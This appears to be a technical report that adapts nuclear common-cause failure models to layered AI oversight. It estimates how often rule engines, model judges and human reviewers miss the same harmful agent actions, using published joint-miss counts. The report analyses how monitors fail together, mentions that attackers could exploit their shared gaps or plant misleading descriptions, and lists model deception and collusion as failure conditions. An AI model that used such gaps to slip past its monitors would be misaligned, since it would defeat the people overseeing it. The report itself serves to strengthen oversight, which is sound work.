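# Choosing a common-cause failure model for layered AI oversight

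## Why layers of AI oversight fail together, and what reactor safety offers

Operators of AI systems often place several checks between a system and the harm it could do. The need is clearest for agents, AI systems that act through software tools, because a single tool call can delete a production database or push a password to a public repository. Typically, a filter or rule engine first compares the text of each proposed action with known dangerous patterns. Then one or more model judges, which are language models, read the action and return a verdict such as "allow" or "block". Sometimes a human reviewer does the final check. Safety engineers call this arrangement defence in depth, and its value depends on later checks catching what earlier ones miss.

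Reactor engineers have worried since the 1970s about redundant safety equipment, such as backup pumps and valves, failing all at once. They have three standard models for estimating how often this happens: the beta factor model, the multiple Greek letter model and the alpha factor model. Layers of AI oversight can also fail together, but the usual estimate of how often they do is much cruder.

### The multiplication argument

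If one check misses a tenth of harmful actions and a second check also misses a tenth, multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that a hundredth will get past both. This estimate holds only if the errors are independent, meaning that a miss by the first check doesn't change the chance of a miss by the second.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested the assumption on 560 agent actions that the checks should have blocked. Two model judges each missed 59 of them (10.5%), counting a request for human review as a catch. Multiplying their miss rates predicts that both would miss about six of the same actions (1.1%), but both missed 29 (5.2%). When one judge missed a harmful action, the other also missed it about half the time. A third judge from the same vendor, which missed 17% on its own, barely helped. Multiplication predicts that about one action would get past all three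 judges, but 26 did.

Multiplying miss rates worked better for a different pair. Yang's rule engine, a set of 174 text patterns, missed 13.4% of the same actions. Multiplication predicts that the rule engine and one of the two judges would together miss 1.4%, and they missed 1.3%, or seven actions. Pattern matching and a language model seem to miss different actions, at least in this set. Yang does not call the two independent, because a separate test could not establish independence for any pairing of the rule engine with a judge. There was also no attacker adapting to the checks. Still, an operator who multiplies miss rates could be about right for one stack and wrong by a factor of five, or twenty-five, for another.

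### Demands, misses and shared causes

Most of reliability engineering's vocabulary for this problem carries over to AI oversight. A *layer* is one check in the oversight system, whether a filter, a rule engine, a model judge or a human reviewer. A *demand* is one harmful input or action that the layers should stop. In a reactor, a loss of cooling water places a demand on the emergency pumps. A layer that fails to stop a demand *misses* it, and a *joint miss* is two or more layers missing the same demand. The *per-layer miss rate* is the probability that one layer misses a demand, whether or not other layers also miss it. The 10.5% for each of Yang's two judges therefore includes the 29 actions that both let through.

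The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for Conducting Common Cause Failure Analysis in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (1992) defines *common-cause failure* as multiple failures that stem from a shared root cause not already shown in the system model. This last condition prevents double counting. For example, if two judges run on one cloud service and the analyst has included that service in the system diagram, its outages are already in the calculation. Common-cause models cover the shared causes that the diagram leaves out. Analysts apply them to a *common-cause group*, a set of components that they treat as alike and vulnerable to the same causes. Three judges from one vendor would be a natural example.

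A *coupling factor* is whatever lets one cause affect several layers. The most obvious one in AI oversight is a shared base model, since two judges that run on the same model are likely to miss the same problems. Reactor engineers faced a similar problem when they replaced analogue controls with digital ones. Wyman and Johnson warn in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* that identical software in identical redundant systems can fail simultaneously. They observe that hardware failures from a single cause are often spread out over time, which has helped existing plants cope with them. Two copies of a judge that read the same action at the same moment would have no such interval between their failures.

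Using judges from different vendors may not reduce the overlap in their misses. When Yang added a judge from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to a panel of four judges from two other vendors, its misses overlapped with those of all four about as strongly as the misses of same-vendor judges did. Shared training data is a plausible cause, because developers draw on much of the same public text, but Yang's measurements do not isolate its effect.

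Judges can also fail together because they share a prompt. All of Yang's judges used one template, which asked them to rate five dimensions of risk. If a template like that omits the dimension that matters for some action, every judge that uses it has the same gap. Other shared context can in principle have the same effect. In an early collection, the software that ran Yang's judges added an index of project notes to their context. When Yang repeated the collection without the index, only a few verdicts changed, so a coupling factor can be present and have little effect.

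Layers may also depend on the same source document. Each of Yang's actions came with a human-written description, which Yang hid from the judges in the main measurements. On one group of actions, showing the description to the DeepSeek judge cut its misses from five to none. A description that was wrong, or that an attacker had planted, could do as much harm, because every layer that relied on it would err together. Some demands are also hard for almost any check, so even layers with nothing in common will tend to miss them together.

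### When does a joint miss become a system failure?

The answer depends on how the system combines its layers' verdicts. Under the *any-layer rule*, one objection stops an action, so the system fails only when every layer misses. Yang's stacks work this way. But one mistaken objection also stops a harmless action, and each new layer adds false alarms. An operator who finds the false alarms too disruptive may prefer the *majority rule*, which stops an action only if most of the layers object. The system can then fail while some layers are still working. *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, a NASA paper by Stott, Britton and colleagues on applying the reactor models to spacecraft, uses the equivalent hardware case as its main example, a system of three similar components that fails as soon as any two of them do.

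An invented example shows why the decision rule matters for the choice of model. Three similar judges face 1,000 demands. Exactly two judges miss 30 of these demands, split evenly among the three possible pairs, and all three miss another 10. Counting only these misses, an any-layer system lets 10 demands through and a majority system lets 40 through.

Suppose an analyst knows only how many of each judge's misses are shared with at least one other judge. That number is 30, because each judge takes part in 20 of the two-judge misses and all 10 of the three-judge misses. If the analyst assumes that a shared miss always defeats every judge, the estimate will be 30 demands missed by all three. This is three times too high for the any-layer system. It is a quarter too low for the majority system, because the assumption replaces 30 two-judge misses with only 20 extra three-judge misses. The basic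 beta-factor model makes this assumption, so it can overestimate failures in one oversight system and underestimate them in another.

### Shared weaknesses among alignment techniques

A similar problem with redundancy arises earlier, when developers combine several techniques to train a model to behave safely. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) begins with the two extremes. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, and a disaster requires all ten to fail, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion when the failures are independent and 0.1 when they are perfectly correlated. In the correlated case, nine of the techniques add no protection.

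To see roughly where real techniques fall, Dung and Mai compared seven. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs, and RLAIF uses ratings from another AI that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the internal activity associated with concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into pieces for weaker AIs, then trains those AIs on the combined result.

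For each technique they asked whether it would be likely to fail under seven conditions:

- developers will not pay the extra cost of safety;
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
- models learn early in training to fake good behaviour;
- AI systems collude;
- narrow training on something like insecure code makes a model misbehave broadly (emergent misalignment);
- judging a task is about as hard as doing it;
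- a model carries its safety training into new situations in a dangerous way.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard judging | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | holds | fails | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| RLAIF | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Weak-to-strong | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
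| Debate | unclear | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Representation engineering | holds | holds | fails | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| Scientist AI | fails | unclear | holds | unclear | holds | holds | holds |
| Iterated amplification | fails | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | fails |

The three techniques that are easiest to adopt, RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation, have almost the same failure modes. Dung and Mai attribute this to the training pipeline that all three rely on, which reactor engineers would call a coupling factor. Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation. Debate and representation engineering share only that vulnerability, so Dung and Mai suggest studying whether developers could combine them.

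The table is useful as a list of places to look for shared causes, but it cannot supply a joint failure rate. A "fails" entry means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition, so the same entries can fit very different joint rates. Suppose a condition holds half the time, and two techniques each fail in 20% of cases while it holds and never otherwise. Each fails in 10% of cases overall, so multiplying their rates predicts that both fail in 1%. If their failures are independent while the condition holds, both fail in 2% of cases. If their failures always coincide, both fail in 10%.

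The entries are also judgement calls. Dung and Mai describe the exercise as exploratory, and their text and table are sometimes inconsistent. In the text, they suggest that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but in the table they mark it as prone to neither. They focus on methods that make a model safe through its training and design, so most of the seven techniques are not layers in an oversight stack. They note that one of them, Scientist AI, might also serve as a guardrail for other AI systems, which would make it a layer. The comparison is still somewhat relevant to model judges, because developers train language models with several of these methods. Estimating how often the layers of a particular system miss together requires counts of failures and a method that works when those counts are small.

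### How reactor analysts came to the problem

Reactor designers routinely build in redundancy, installing two or three pumps where one would do. Kelly and Hemphill (1988) point out in *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events* that this approach assumes the units fail independently. A design flaw in a valve, or the same maintenance mistake on every pump, breaks that assumption and can disable the backups along with the original.

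The tools for analysing such systems came from aerospace. Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in 1961 for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. A fault tree is a diagram that shows how failures of individual parts combine to make the whole system fail. The nuclear industry adopted the method in the 1970s. As Stott and colleagues recount, the reactor risk study WASH-1400 brought "common mode" failures into the analysis in 1975, but its estimates for them were poor. Joel Yellin of the Rand Corporation called the validity of the procedure behind those estimates "extremely weak".

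Fleming proposed the beta factor in the same year. It uses a single number for all sharing, the fraction of a component's failures that it shares with others. Two refinements followed in the 1980s. The multiple Greek letter model adds fractions for failures that spread to a third component, a fourth and so on. The alpha factor model starts from failure events instead of components, and gives the fraction of events that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on up to the whole group.

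*Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (Mosleh and Fleming, 1988), usually called NUREG/CR-4780, gave analysts a common guide. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) produced it jointly with the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body. An updated guide, NUREG/CR-5485, followed in 1998. The problem persists, and in its guidance on rating plant deficiencies, the NRC reports that a raised potential for common-cause failure often contributes substantially to a deficiency's risk.

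All three are *ratio models*. Joint failures are rare, so a single plant may never have recorded one, but its records usually contain enough ordinary failures to estimate how often a pump fails. With each model, the analyst therefore takes the failure rate from the plant and the sharing fractions from somewhere with more data, typically a database that pools many plants. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, describe the alpha factor model as resting on an empirical ratio between independent and common-cause failures. An AI operator is in much the same position. A few hundred test cases will give a fair estimate of one judge's miss rate, but in Yang's data the rule engine and four judges all missed the same action only twice in 560.

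This kind of borrowing works only if the fractions also hold in the new setting. Stott and colleagues wrote their paper because NASA's Constellation programme had required alpha factors for its spacecraft, but the generic values came from nuclear plants, and the method included assumptions about how those plants tested their equipment.

The early evidence for AI judges is mixed. Yang also ran the same actions under different conditions and with older versions of some of the judges. One older version missed 21 harmful actions, while its newer version had missed 95 in the main run. Yet the correlations between judges' misses, here counting requests for human review as misses, barely changed, from 0.33–0.60 in the main run to 0.34–0.58 with the older versions. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to measure a miss rate locally and take the sharing fraction from elsewhere, although a correlation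 is not quite a sharing fraction. But on another team's collection of risky commands, where every layer missed most cases, the rule engine and the judges no longer looked close to independent and were about midway between independence and complete overlap.

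## Turning an oversight system and its logs into counts of joint misses

Some joint misses result from how an operator connected the layers, and an analyst can diagram those directly. To model the rest, the analyst needs separate counts of the demands that exactly one layer missed, that exactly two missed, and so on up to the whole group.

### Which dependencies belong in the diagram?

NUREG/CR-5485, the 1998 guide to common-cause analysis, sorts dependencies by where they come from. Some are part of the design. For example, a pump needs electricity, and a failed valve can overload the next one in line. Others come from outside the design, such as a flood or a maintenance crew that works on every pump. Analysts usually put dependencies with known mechanisms in the system diagram and use a common-cause model for the rest.

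The same division works for AI oversight. Suppose a logging service passes each proposed command to three model judges but cuts off anything after 2,000 characters. A harmful instruction at the end of a long command would get past all three, and the analyst can draw this as one event that defeats every judge. Or suppose a filter crashes and sends everything to a human reviewer, who falls behind and starts approving actions unread. The analyst can draw this too, because the mechanism is known. But the analyst can't draw a specific event for whatever two language models both failed to learn in training, so the common-cause model covers that dependency.

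The counts must exclude misses whose causes are already in the diagram. If the diagram includes truncated commands, for example, the misses they cause must be removed from the test results before anyone estimates a sharing fraction.

The NRC still uses the NUREG/CR-5485 definition of a common-cause group, whose members are usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. Under this definition, neither a rule engine nor a person belongs in a group with model judges.

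### A reviewer who sees only what a judge flags

Human reviewers often depend on the AI layers in a way the analyst can show in a diagram. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what AI companies have disclosed about people checking the work of their internal agents. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. After automated filtering and AI summaries, people read about 50 of the flagged transcripts. If the monitor doesn't flag a transcript, these reviewers will not see it, however careful they are.

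A small fault tree shows what this does to the arithmetic. Take one judge that can allow an action, block it or refer it to a person. A harmful action goes ahead if either of these happens:

- the judge allows it, so the reviewer never sees it;
- the judge refers it, **and** the reviewer approves it.

Suppose the judge allows 8% of harmful actions and refers another 4% to the reviewer, who wrongly approves a tenth of those. The allowed actions skip review, so 8% + 0.4% = 8.4% of harmful actions go ahead. An analyst who treated the reviewer as an independent last layer would multiply the 12% that the judge did not block by a tenth and get 1.2%, a seventh of the correct figure. With several judges, an action skips review when every judge allows it, and the common-cause model gives the probability of that event.

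An experiment at Google DeepMind suggests how many errors can fall in the first branch. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had both an AI rater and groups of people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences. They then used the people's majority verdict for the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident and the AI's rating for the rest. The people did better than the AI on those 280 (71.3% correct against 60.5%), and accuracy on the whole set rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. But these figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors in all, and that about 125 of them were on the sentences it rated more confidently, where the combined ratings kept every error. Even perfect reviewers of the 280 could have raised accuracy only to about 93.5%. The errors include true sentences marked false as well as false ones marked true, so they are not all misses, but the same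 kind of limit applies to misses.

### A reviewer who sees the judge's verdict

Other reviewers look at every action with the judge's opinion on the screen, so they could in principle catch anything the judge misses. To estimate how often they do, the analyst needs the conditional probability that the reviewer misses a demand given that the judge has missed it.

This chance can be far higher than the reviewer's ordinary error rate. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A related experiment by Gaube and colleagues used advice written by people,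 some of it labelled as coming from an AI. Bad advice reduced accuracy whichever label it carried, so hiding that a verdict came from a machine may not help much.

A judge can also mislead people by not flagging a problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias in aviation and monitoring tasks, where people follow an automated system's bad advice and also overlook problems it fails to flag. The size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people feel.

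A study of AI-generated product advertisements is consistent with this, though the stakes were lower. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) showed reviewers the findings of AI judges on 60 video ads, and the majority marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers who saw the same ads with the findings hidden marked an average of 26%. One of those two had also taken part in the first round, and marked 57% of scenes with the findings and 19% without. Among scenes that more than one person saw, reviewers tended to agree on problems the product judge had flagged, but 26 of the 29 problems it had not flagged were each marked by only one reviewer.

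It isn't clear how much of this is deference. The judge's findings may have helped people see real defects, and there were no independent labels for these ads to check against. The problems the judge failed to flag may also have been harder for anyone to spot. Under either explanation, people are a weak backstop for an oversight system in the cases where the judge fails.

The interface also affects whether AI assistance helps raters. Jain and colleagues tried ten forms of assistance on their low-confidence sentences. Showing the AI's label, confidence and explanation made people rely on it too much. Showing only search results and quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. But as raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading forms of assistance made their ratings worse. A conditional probability measured in the first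 week of a review programme may therefore be out of date by the tenth week.

This also applies to AI judges. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening step could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the underlying evidence. AI judges that run in sequence and read one another's conclusions therefore also require conditional probabilities. Telling them to ignore earlier conclusions has a drawback, because the same study found that suppressing such changes can also remove helpful corrections.

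### Dependence levels from human reliability analysis

When reactor analysts have no data for the conditional probability, they can estimate it with a standard method from a 1983 handbook on operator error, the *Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction* (THERP). The analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence between an earlier action and a later one, based on factors such as how close together they are in time and place. Each level has a formula for the probability that the later action fails after the earlier one has failed. In the formulas, *k* is the probability that the later action would fail if it were independent of the earlier one.

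| Level | Degree of dependence | Chance of failure after an earlier failure | Result if *k* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | *k* | 10% |
| Low | 5% | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 14.5% |
| Moderate | 14.3% | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 22.9% |
| High | 50% | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 55% |
| Complete | 100% | 1 | 100% |

The degree of dependence is a weight from 0%, where the later action fails at its usual rate, to 100%, where it always fails if the earlier one does.

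Taewon Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the weights never had a documented basis. The handbook itself recommended revising them once there were data, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park turn the formula round so that the weight can come from counts. If the first action failed *w* times, and the second also failed on *m* of those occasions, then

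degree of dependence = (*m*/*w* − *k*) / (1 − *k*).

The formula was tested on student operators starting up a simulated reactor. The eight pairs of actions in the worked example had estimated degrees of dependence from 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials and only one or two joint failures, and *k* had to come from another method. The estimates are too uncertain to use elsewhere, but the formula is useful.

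It gives a degree of dependence of about 75% for the inexperienced mammogram readers and 45% for the very experienced. These figures are probably somewhat high, because they use the error rate with correct suggestions as *k*, and the readers would presumably have made more errors with no suggestion. Still, they are much closer to THERP's "high" level than to "low" or "moderate". Reading mammograms is a different job from approving an agent's tool calls, but an operator with no measurements would do better to start by assuming high dependence than independence.

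An operator can also measure it with a set of harmful actions that the judge is known to miss. Some reviewers see these actions with the judge's verdict, which gives *m*/*w*, and others see them without it, which gives *k*. Both groups need to review actions that the judge misses because these may be harder than average. If they are, using the reviewers' ordinary error rate for *k* would make the reviewers look more deferential than they are.

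### The basic parameter model

This sorting leaves the common-cause group, such as a set of similar judges that all read the same action and do not see each other's verdicts. The *basic parameter model* describes how the members of such a group fail, alone and together. The beta factor, multiple Greek letter and alpha factor models all express that model's quantities using fractions that are easier to estimate or borrow.

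Take three judges, A, B and C. When A misses a demand, there are four possibilities: only A misses it, A and B do, A and C do, or all three do. The model assumes that the judges are alike, so every judge has the same chance *Q*₁ of missing a demand alone, and every pair has the same chance *Q*₂ of being the only two to miss it. *Q*₃ is the chance that all three miss. The per-layer miss rate *Q*ₜ is the sum of A's four possibilities:

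*Q*ₜ = *Q*₁ + 2*Q*₂ + *Q*₃.

For a group of *m* layers, the general formula is

*Q*ₜ = Σ C(*m*−1, *k*−1) · *Q*ₖ, summed over *k* from 1 to *m*.

Here *Q*ₖ is the chance that *k* particular layers miss a demand and the rest catch it. C(*m*−1, *k*−1) is the number of ways to choose which *k*−1 of the other *m*−1 layers miss the demand along with a given layer. With four layers, the formula becomes *Q*₁ + 3*Q*₂ + 3*Q*₃ + *Q*₄.

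The estimates come straight from counts. If exactly *k* layers missed *n*ₖ of *N* demands, then

*Q*ₖ = *n*ₖ / (C(*m*, *k*) · *N*).

Dividing by C(*m*, *k*) spreads the count evenly over all groups of *k* layers that could have produced it. Three judges let a demand through with probability *Q*₃ under the any-layer rule and 3*Q*₂ + *Q*₃ under the majority rule.

The model also assumes that the events behind these probabilities are mutually exclusive. This is true by definition if *Q*₂ means "these two judges missed and the third did not", because only one combination of verdicts can occur on any demand. But reactor analysts usually define *Q*₂ as the probability of a shared cause, such as a bad repair, that disables exactly two pumps. Under that definition, two unrelated failures can happen on the same demand and look like one shared failure. Analysts can often tell the difference for pumps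 by reading the repair reports. A log of AI verdicts doesn't record why a judge missed, and the difference becomes important once the layers miss often.

### What Yang measured

Yang's results can supply the counts because every layer judged every action, including those that another layer had already blocked. Many live systems would not produce such a log, because once a cheap filter has blocked an action, there is little reason to pay for a judge to read it. Nobody then learns whether the judge would have caught it. Live logs also don't label which actions were harmful, so a harmful action that every layer missed looks like any other approved action.

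Each of the 1,119 actions is labeled with the response the layers should have given, which is block for 560, allow for 379 and warn for 180. Only the 560 actions labeled block count as demands, and they come from three collections.

| Collection | Actions | Should be blocked | How it relates to the rule engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 300 | 129 | Its developers tuned the rules on these actions |
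| Independent | 630 | 344 | Written after an early release, but developers later added rules for cases it missed |
| External | 189 | 87 | Mostly cloud and infrastructure commands that the default rules do not target |

The differences matter most for the rule engine, which missed about 6% of harmful actions in each of the first two collections and 53% in the external one. The external collection also leans towards clear cases, because Yang used only actions on which two sets of labels agreed. A language model helped to write the collection and label it, and a person then relabelled all 224 candidates without seeing the first labels.

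Three of the four judges are Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, and the fourth is OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Claude judges read the actions in batches of ten. The GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older archive, in batches of 90, with no record of the exact model version or the prompt around the cases. When the Claude judges reread a sample of actions one at a time, about one verdict in ten changed.

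Yang also logged which model answered each call to the Claude judges. The Opus judge was supposed to run on Claude Opus 5, but the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of its 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, nothing else in the record showed the switch. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the harmful actions in the external collection and 32% of those in the internal one, so any comparison of the Opus judge across collections is partly a comparison of two models. An operator who logs only the model name from a configuration file could fail to notice such a switch, or could count two judges as different when one model is answering for both.

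The counts describe how these layers handled a fixed set of actions. An adaptive attacker who looked for the layers' shared gaps could cause many more joint misses.

### Is a request for human review a catch?

Each layer could return one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. A review verdict asks a person to decide. Yang's study had no human reviewer, so it could not show whether a request for review would have stopped the action. Yang therefore scored everything twice, counting review as a catch under the PRIMARY rule and as a miss under the STRICT rule. Both rules count allow and warn as misses.

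The choice made a large difference because GPT-5.5 asked for review much more often than the others. It did so on 47 of the 560 demands, against 17 for Haiku, 12 for Sonnet and 2 for Opus. Yang lists five conclusions that changed when review stopped counting as a catch:

- GPT-5.5's misses rose from 8 to 55, so it went from being far better than the other judges to being similar to them.
- The correlations between its misses and theirs rose from 0.15–0.25 to 0.33–0.41, closer to the 0.45–0.60 among the Claude judges but still below it.
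- Stacks of the rule engine and one judge significantly beat pairs of judges in all 12 comparisons on the independent collection, up from 6.
- Adding GPT-5.5 to the three Claude judges stopped 13 more actions, down from 21.
- The apparent advantage of pairing judges from different vendors roughly halved.

Yang calls these reversals, which is a little strong, because GPT-5.5 still had the fewest misses of the four judges and still added something to the other three. All five changes have the same cause. Under PRIMARY, a judge gets full credit for passing a decision to someone else, so a judge that does this often will look both accurate and unlike the other judges.

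PRIMARY assumes a reviewer who catches every harmful action that a judge refers, and STRICT assumes one who catches none. Real reviewers will be somewhere between, so the gap between the two scores shows how much the reviewer could matter. All four judges missed 5 demands under PRIMARY and 19 under STRICT. In the other 14, no judge blocked the action but at least one referred it. A reviewer who wrongly approves a fraction *h* of those 14 would let 5 + 14*h* harmful actions go ahead, or about 6 if *h* is 10%. Multiplying all 19 by 10% would give about 2, which is too low because the reviewer never sees the 5 actions that no judge referred.

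With the rule engine added, two demands got through under both scoring rules. No layer had referred either for review, so even a perfect reviewer who saw only referrals would not have stopped them.

STRICT is the better basis for comparing common-cause models because it measures what the automated layers stop by themselves. The diagram accounts for the reviewer separately, and the operator can enter a measured error rate there.

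### From published totals to *n*ₖ

Yang does not publish the number of demands missed by exactly one, two, three or four judges, but the published totals are enough to work it out. Adding each Claude judge's review verdicts to its PRIMARY misses gives the STRICT totals:

- Haiku missed 59 + 17 = 76;
- Opus missed 59 + 2 = 61;
- Sonnet missed 95 + 12 = 107.

The three totals add up to 244. Haiku and Opus missed 35 of the same demands, Haiku and Sonnet 52, and Opus and Sonnet 53, which makes 140 pairwise coincidences. All three missed the same 32 demands.

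These figures overlap. A demand that all three judges missed appears in all three individual totals and in all three pair totals. The method known as inclusion–exclusion removes the repeats, and the simplest way to apply it is to start from the largest group:

- *n*₃ = 32
- *n*₂ = 140 − 3 × 32 = 44
- *n*₁ = 244 − 2 × 44 − 3 × 32 = 60

At least one Claude judge therefore missed 136 demands, and all three caught the other 424.

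For four judges, GPT-5.5's 55 misses raise the individual total to 299. It shared 31 misses with Haiku, 27 with Opus and 32 with Sonnet, so there are 230 pairwise coincidences. All four judges missed 19 demands. Yang also reports how many extra demands the fourth judge catches when added to each possible set of three: 0, 3, 6 and 13. Each of these is a number of demands that exactly three judges missed, because the fourth caught them. This gives:

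- *n*₄ = 19
- *n*₃ = 0 + 3 + 6 + 13 = 22
- *n*₂ = 230 − 3 × 22 − 6 × 19 = 50
- *n*₁ = 299 − 2 × 50 − 3 × 22 − 4 × 19 = 57

A demand that all four judges missed contains six different pairs, which is why the third line subtracts six times 19.

Dividing by the number of possible groups and by 560 gives the basic parameters.

| | Three Claude judges | Four judges |
|---|---|---|
| *n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃, *n*₄ | 60, 44, 32, – | 57, 50, 22, 19 |
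| *Q*₁ | 3.57% | 2.54% |
| *Q*₂ | 2.62% | 1.49% |
| *Q*₃ | 5.71% | 0.98% |
| *Q*₄ | – | 3.39% |
| *Q*ₜ | 14.5% | 13.3% |

For the three Claude judges, *Q*₁ + 2*Q*₂ + *Q*₃ comes to 14.5%, which is also the average of their individual miss rates. Many of the demands in the table that several judges miss are missed by all of them, so misses don't become steadily rarer as more judges share them. All three Claude judges are more likely to miss a demand together than a particular pair is to miss it while the third catches it. Similarly, in the four-judge group, *Q*₄ is more than three times *Q*₃.

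The three Claude judges are not really alike. Of the 44 demands that exactly two of them missed, Haiku and Opus account for only 3, Haiku and Sonnet for 20, and Opus and Sonnet for 21, but the model assigns about 15 to each pair. This equal split does not affect the estimate for all three together, since *Q*₃ comes directly from the 32 demands that all three missed. It matters if an operator wants to keep only two judges, because the model predicts that any pair will miss about 47 demands together, while Haiku and Opus missed 35.

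### How many coincidences would chance produce?

Two judges whose errors are independent will still miss some of the same demands. If Haiku missed 76 of 560 demands and Opus missed 61, the expected overlap would be 76 × 61 / 560, or about 8. The same calculation gives about 15 for Haiku and Sonnet and 12 for Opus and Sonnet. Chance alone would produce about 34 of the 140 pairwise coincidences.

| Claude judges that missed the demand | Observed | Expected if independent |
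|---|---|---|
| None | 424 | 349 |
| Exactly one | 60 | 180 |
| Exactly two | 44 | 30 |
| All three | 32 | 1.6 |

The bottom row is the hardest to explain by chance. Independent judges with these miss rates would all miss the same demand once or twice in 560, but these three did so 32 times. The excess doesn't prove that the judges share a defect, since some demands may be hard for any judge.

Reactor analysts can usually ignore chance coincidences. Suppose two pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands and share 5% of their failures. In a million demands, a shared cause would disable both pumps about 50 times, and unrelated failures would coincide about once. Chance coincidences are this rare because their probability is the product of two small failure rates. AI judges that miss 11% to 19% of harmful actions fail far more often, so analysts can't ignore chance coincidences between them.

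The figure of 34 is an upper limit, though, because it assumes that all of the judges' misses could coincide by chance. If a shared cause explains some of them, fewer are left to coincide that way. One model assumes that, for each pair, a shared cause sometimes defeats both judges and their other misses are independent. Fitted to the three pairs, it attributes only about 6 of the 140 coincidences to chance. The right number depends on how shared causes produce misses, which can't be determined from the verdicts alone.

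Chance coincidences also cause double counting when these estimates are put into standard fault-tree software. The software treats *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and *Q*₃ as probabilities of separate causes and adds the ways those causes could coincide, such as a cause that defeats Haiku and Opus occurring alongside an unrelated miss by Sonnet. The observed count for the three Claude judges under the any-layer rule, 32 demands, already includes any such coincidences, so adding them again raises the estimate to about 35. At reactor failure rates, this error would be too small to notice.

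## The beta factor: one number for all shared failures

The basic parameter model needs three probabilities to describe three judges and four to describe four. The beta factor model needs only two numbers, however large the group. One is the per-layer miss rate *Q*ₜ. The other is a fraction, β, which divides each layer's misses into those it makes alone and those that every layer makes together:

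- *Q*₁ = (1 − β)*Q*ₜ is the chance that a particular layer misses a demand alone;
- *Q*ₘ = β*Q*ₜ is the chance that all *m* layers miss it.

The model assigns zero probability to every case in between, so in a group of three judges it excludes a demand that two miss and the third catches.

Fleming's original example had only two components, so a failure could stop only one or both. Govardhan Rao (2026) retells it in *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*. A nuclear plant has two diesel generators for backup power, and either one is enough. Each fails about once in 1,000 hours of running, and β, estimated from US plant records, is 0.133. Suppose the plant needs backup power for 100 hours and nobody can make repairs. The chance that a shared failure stops both generators is about 1.3%, and coincidences between unrelated failures add about 0.7%, for a total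 of 2.0%. An analyst who assumed independence would get 0.9%.

### Assumptions and data

The all-or-nothing split is the model's best-known assumption. It suits a flood in the generator room, which disables every generator. It fits less well for a gap in what language models learn from their training data, because one judge out of three may have learned what the other two missed.

The model also assumes that β stays the same when the miss rate changes, so if a layer's misses double, its shared misses double too. O'Connor and Mosleh identify this assumption as the hypothesis behind using borrowed values of β.

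To estimate β, an analyst divides the layers' shared misses by all their misses:

β = (2*n*₂ + 3*n*₃ + … + *m* *n*ₘ) / (*n*₁ + 2*n*₂ + 3*n*₃ + … + *m* *n*ₘ)

β is a fraction of the layers' misses, not of the demands, so a demand that three layers miss counts three times. The number of demands, *N*, cancels because it would divide both the top and the bottom of the fraction. An analyst can therefore estimate β for a plant that reports each pump failure but doesn't count normal starts. The analyst still needs *N*, or an outside estimate, to get *Q*ₜ.

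The records have to include misses by a single layer. If an operator investigated only the harmful actions that got past all three judges, the records would contain no demands that just one or two judges missed, and β would come out as 1 however often one judge caught what another missed.

### One β for three Claude judges

The three Claude judges, whose *Q*ₜ is 14.5%, made 60 of their 244 misses alone. They shared the other 184 with at least one other judge, so β = 184/244 = 0.754.

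| | All three judges miss (any-layer failure) | At least two miss (majority failure) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 5.7% | 13.6% |
| Predicted by independence | 0.28% | 5.6% |
| Predicted by the beta factor | 11.0% | 11.3% |

The beta factor model's predictions are both much closer to the observed rates than predictions that assume independence. But its predicted rate of any-layer failures is almost twice the observed rate, and its predicted rate of majority failures is about a sixth too low.

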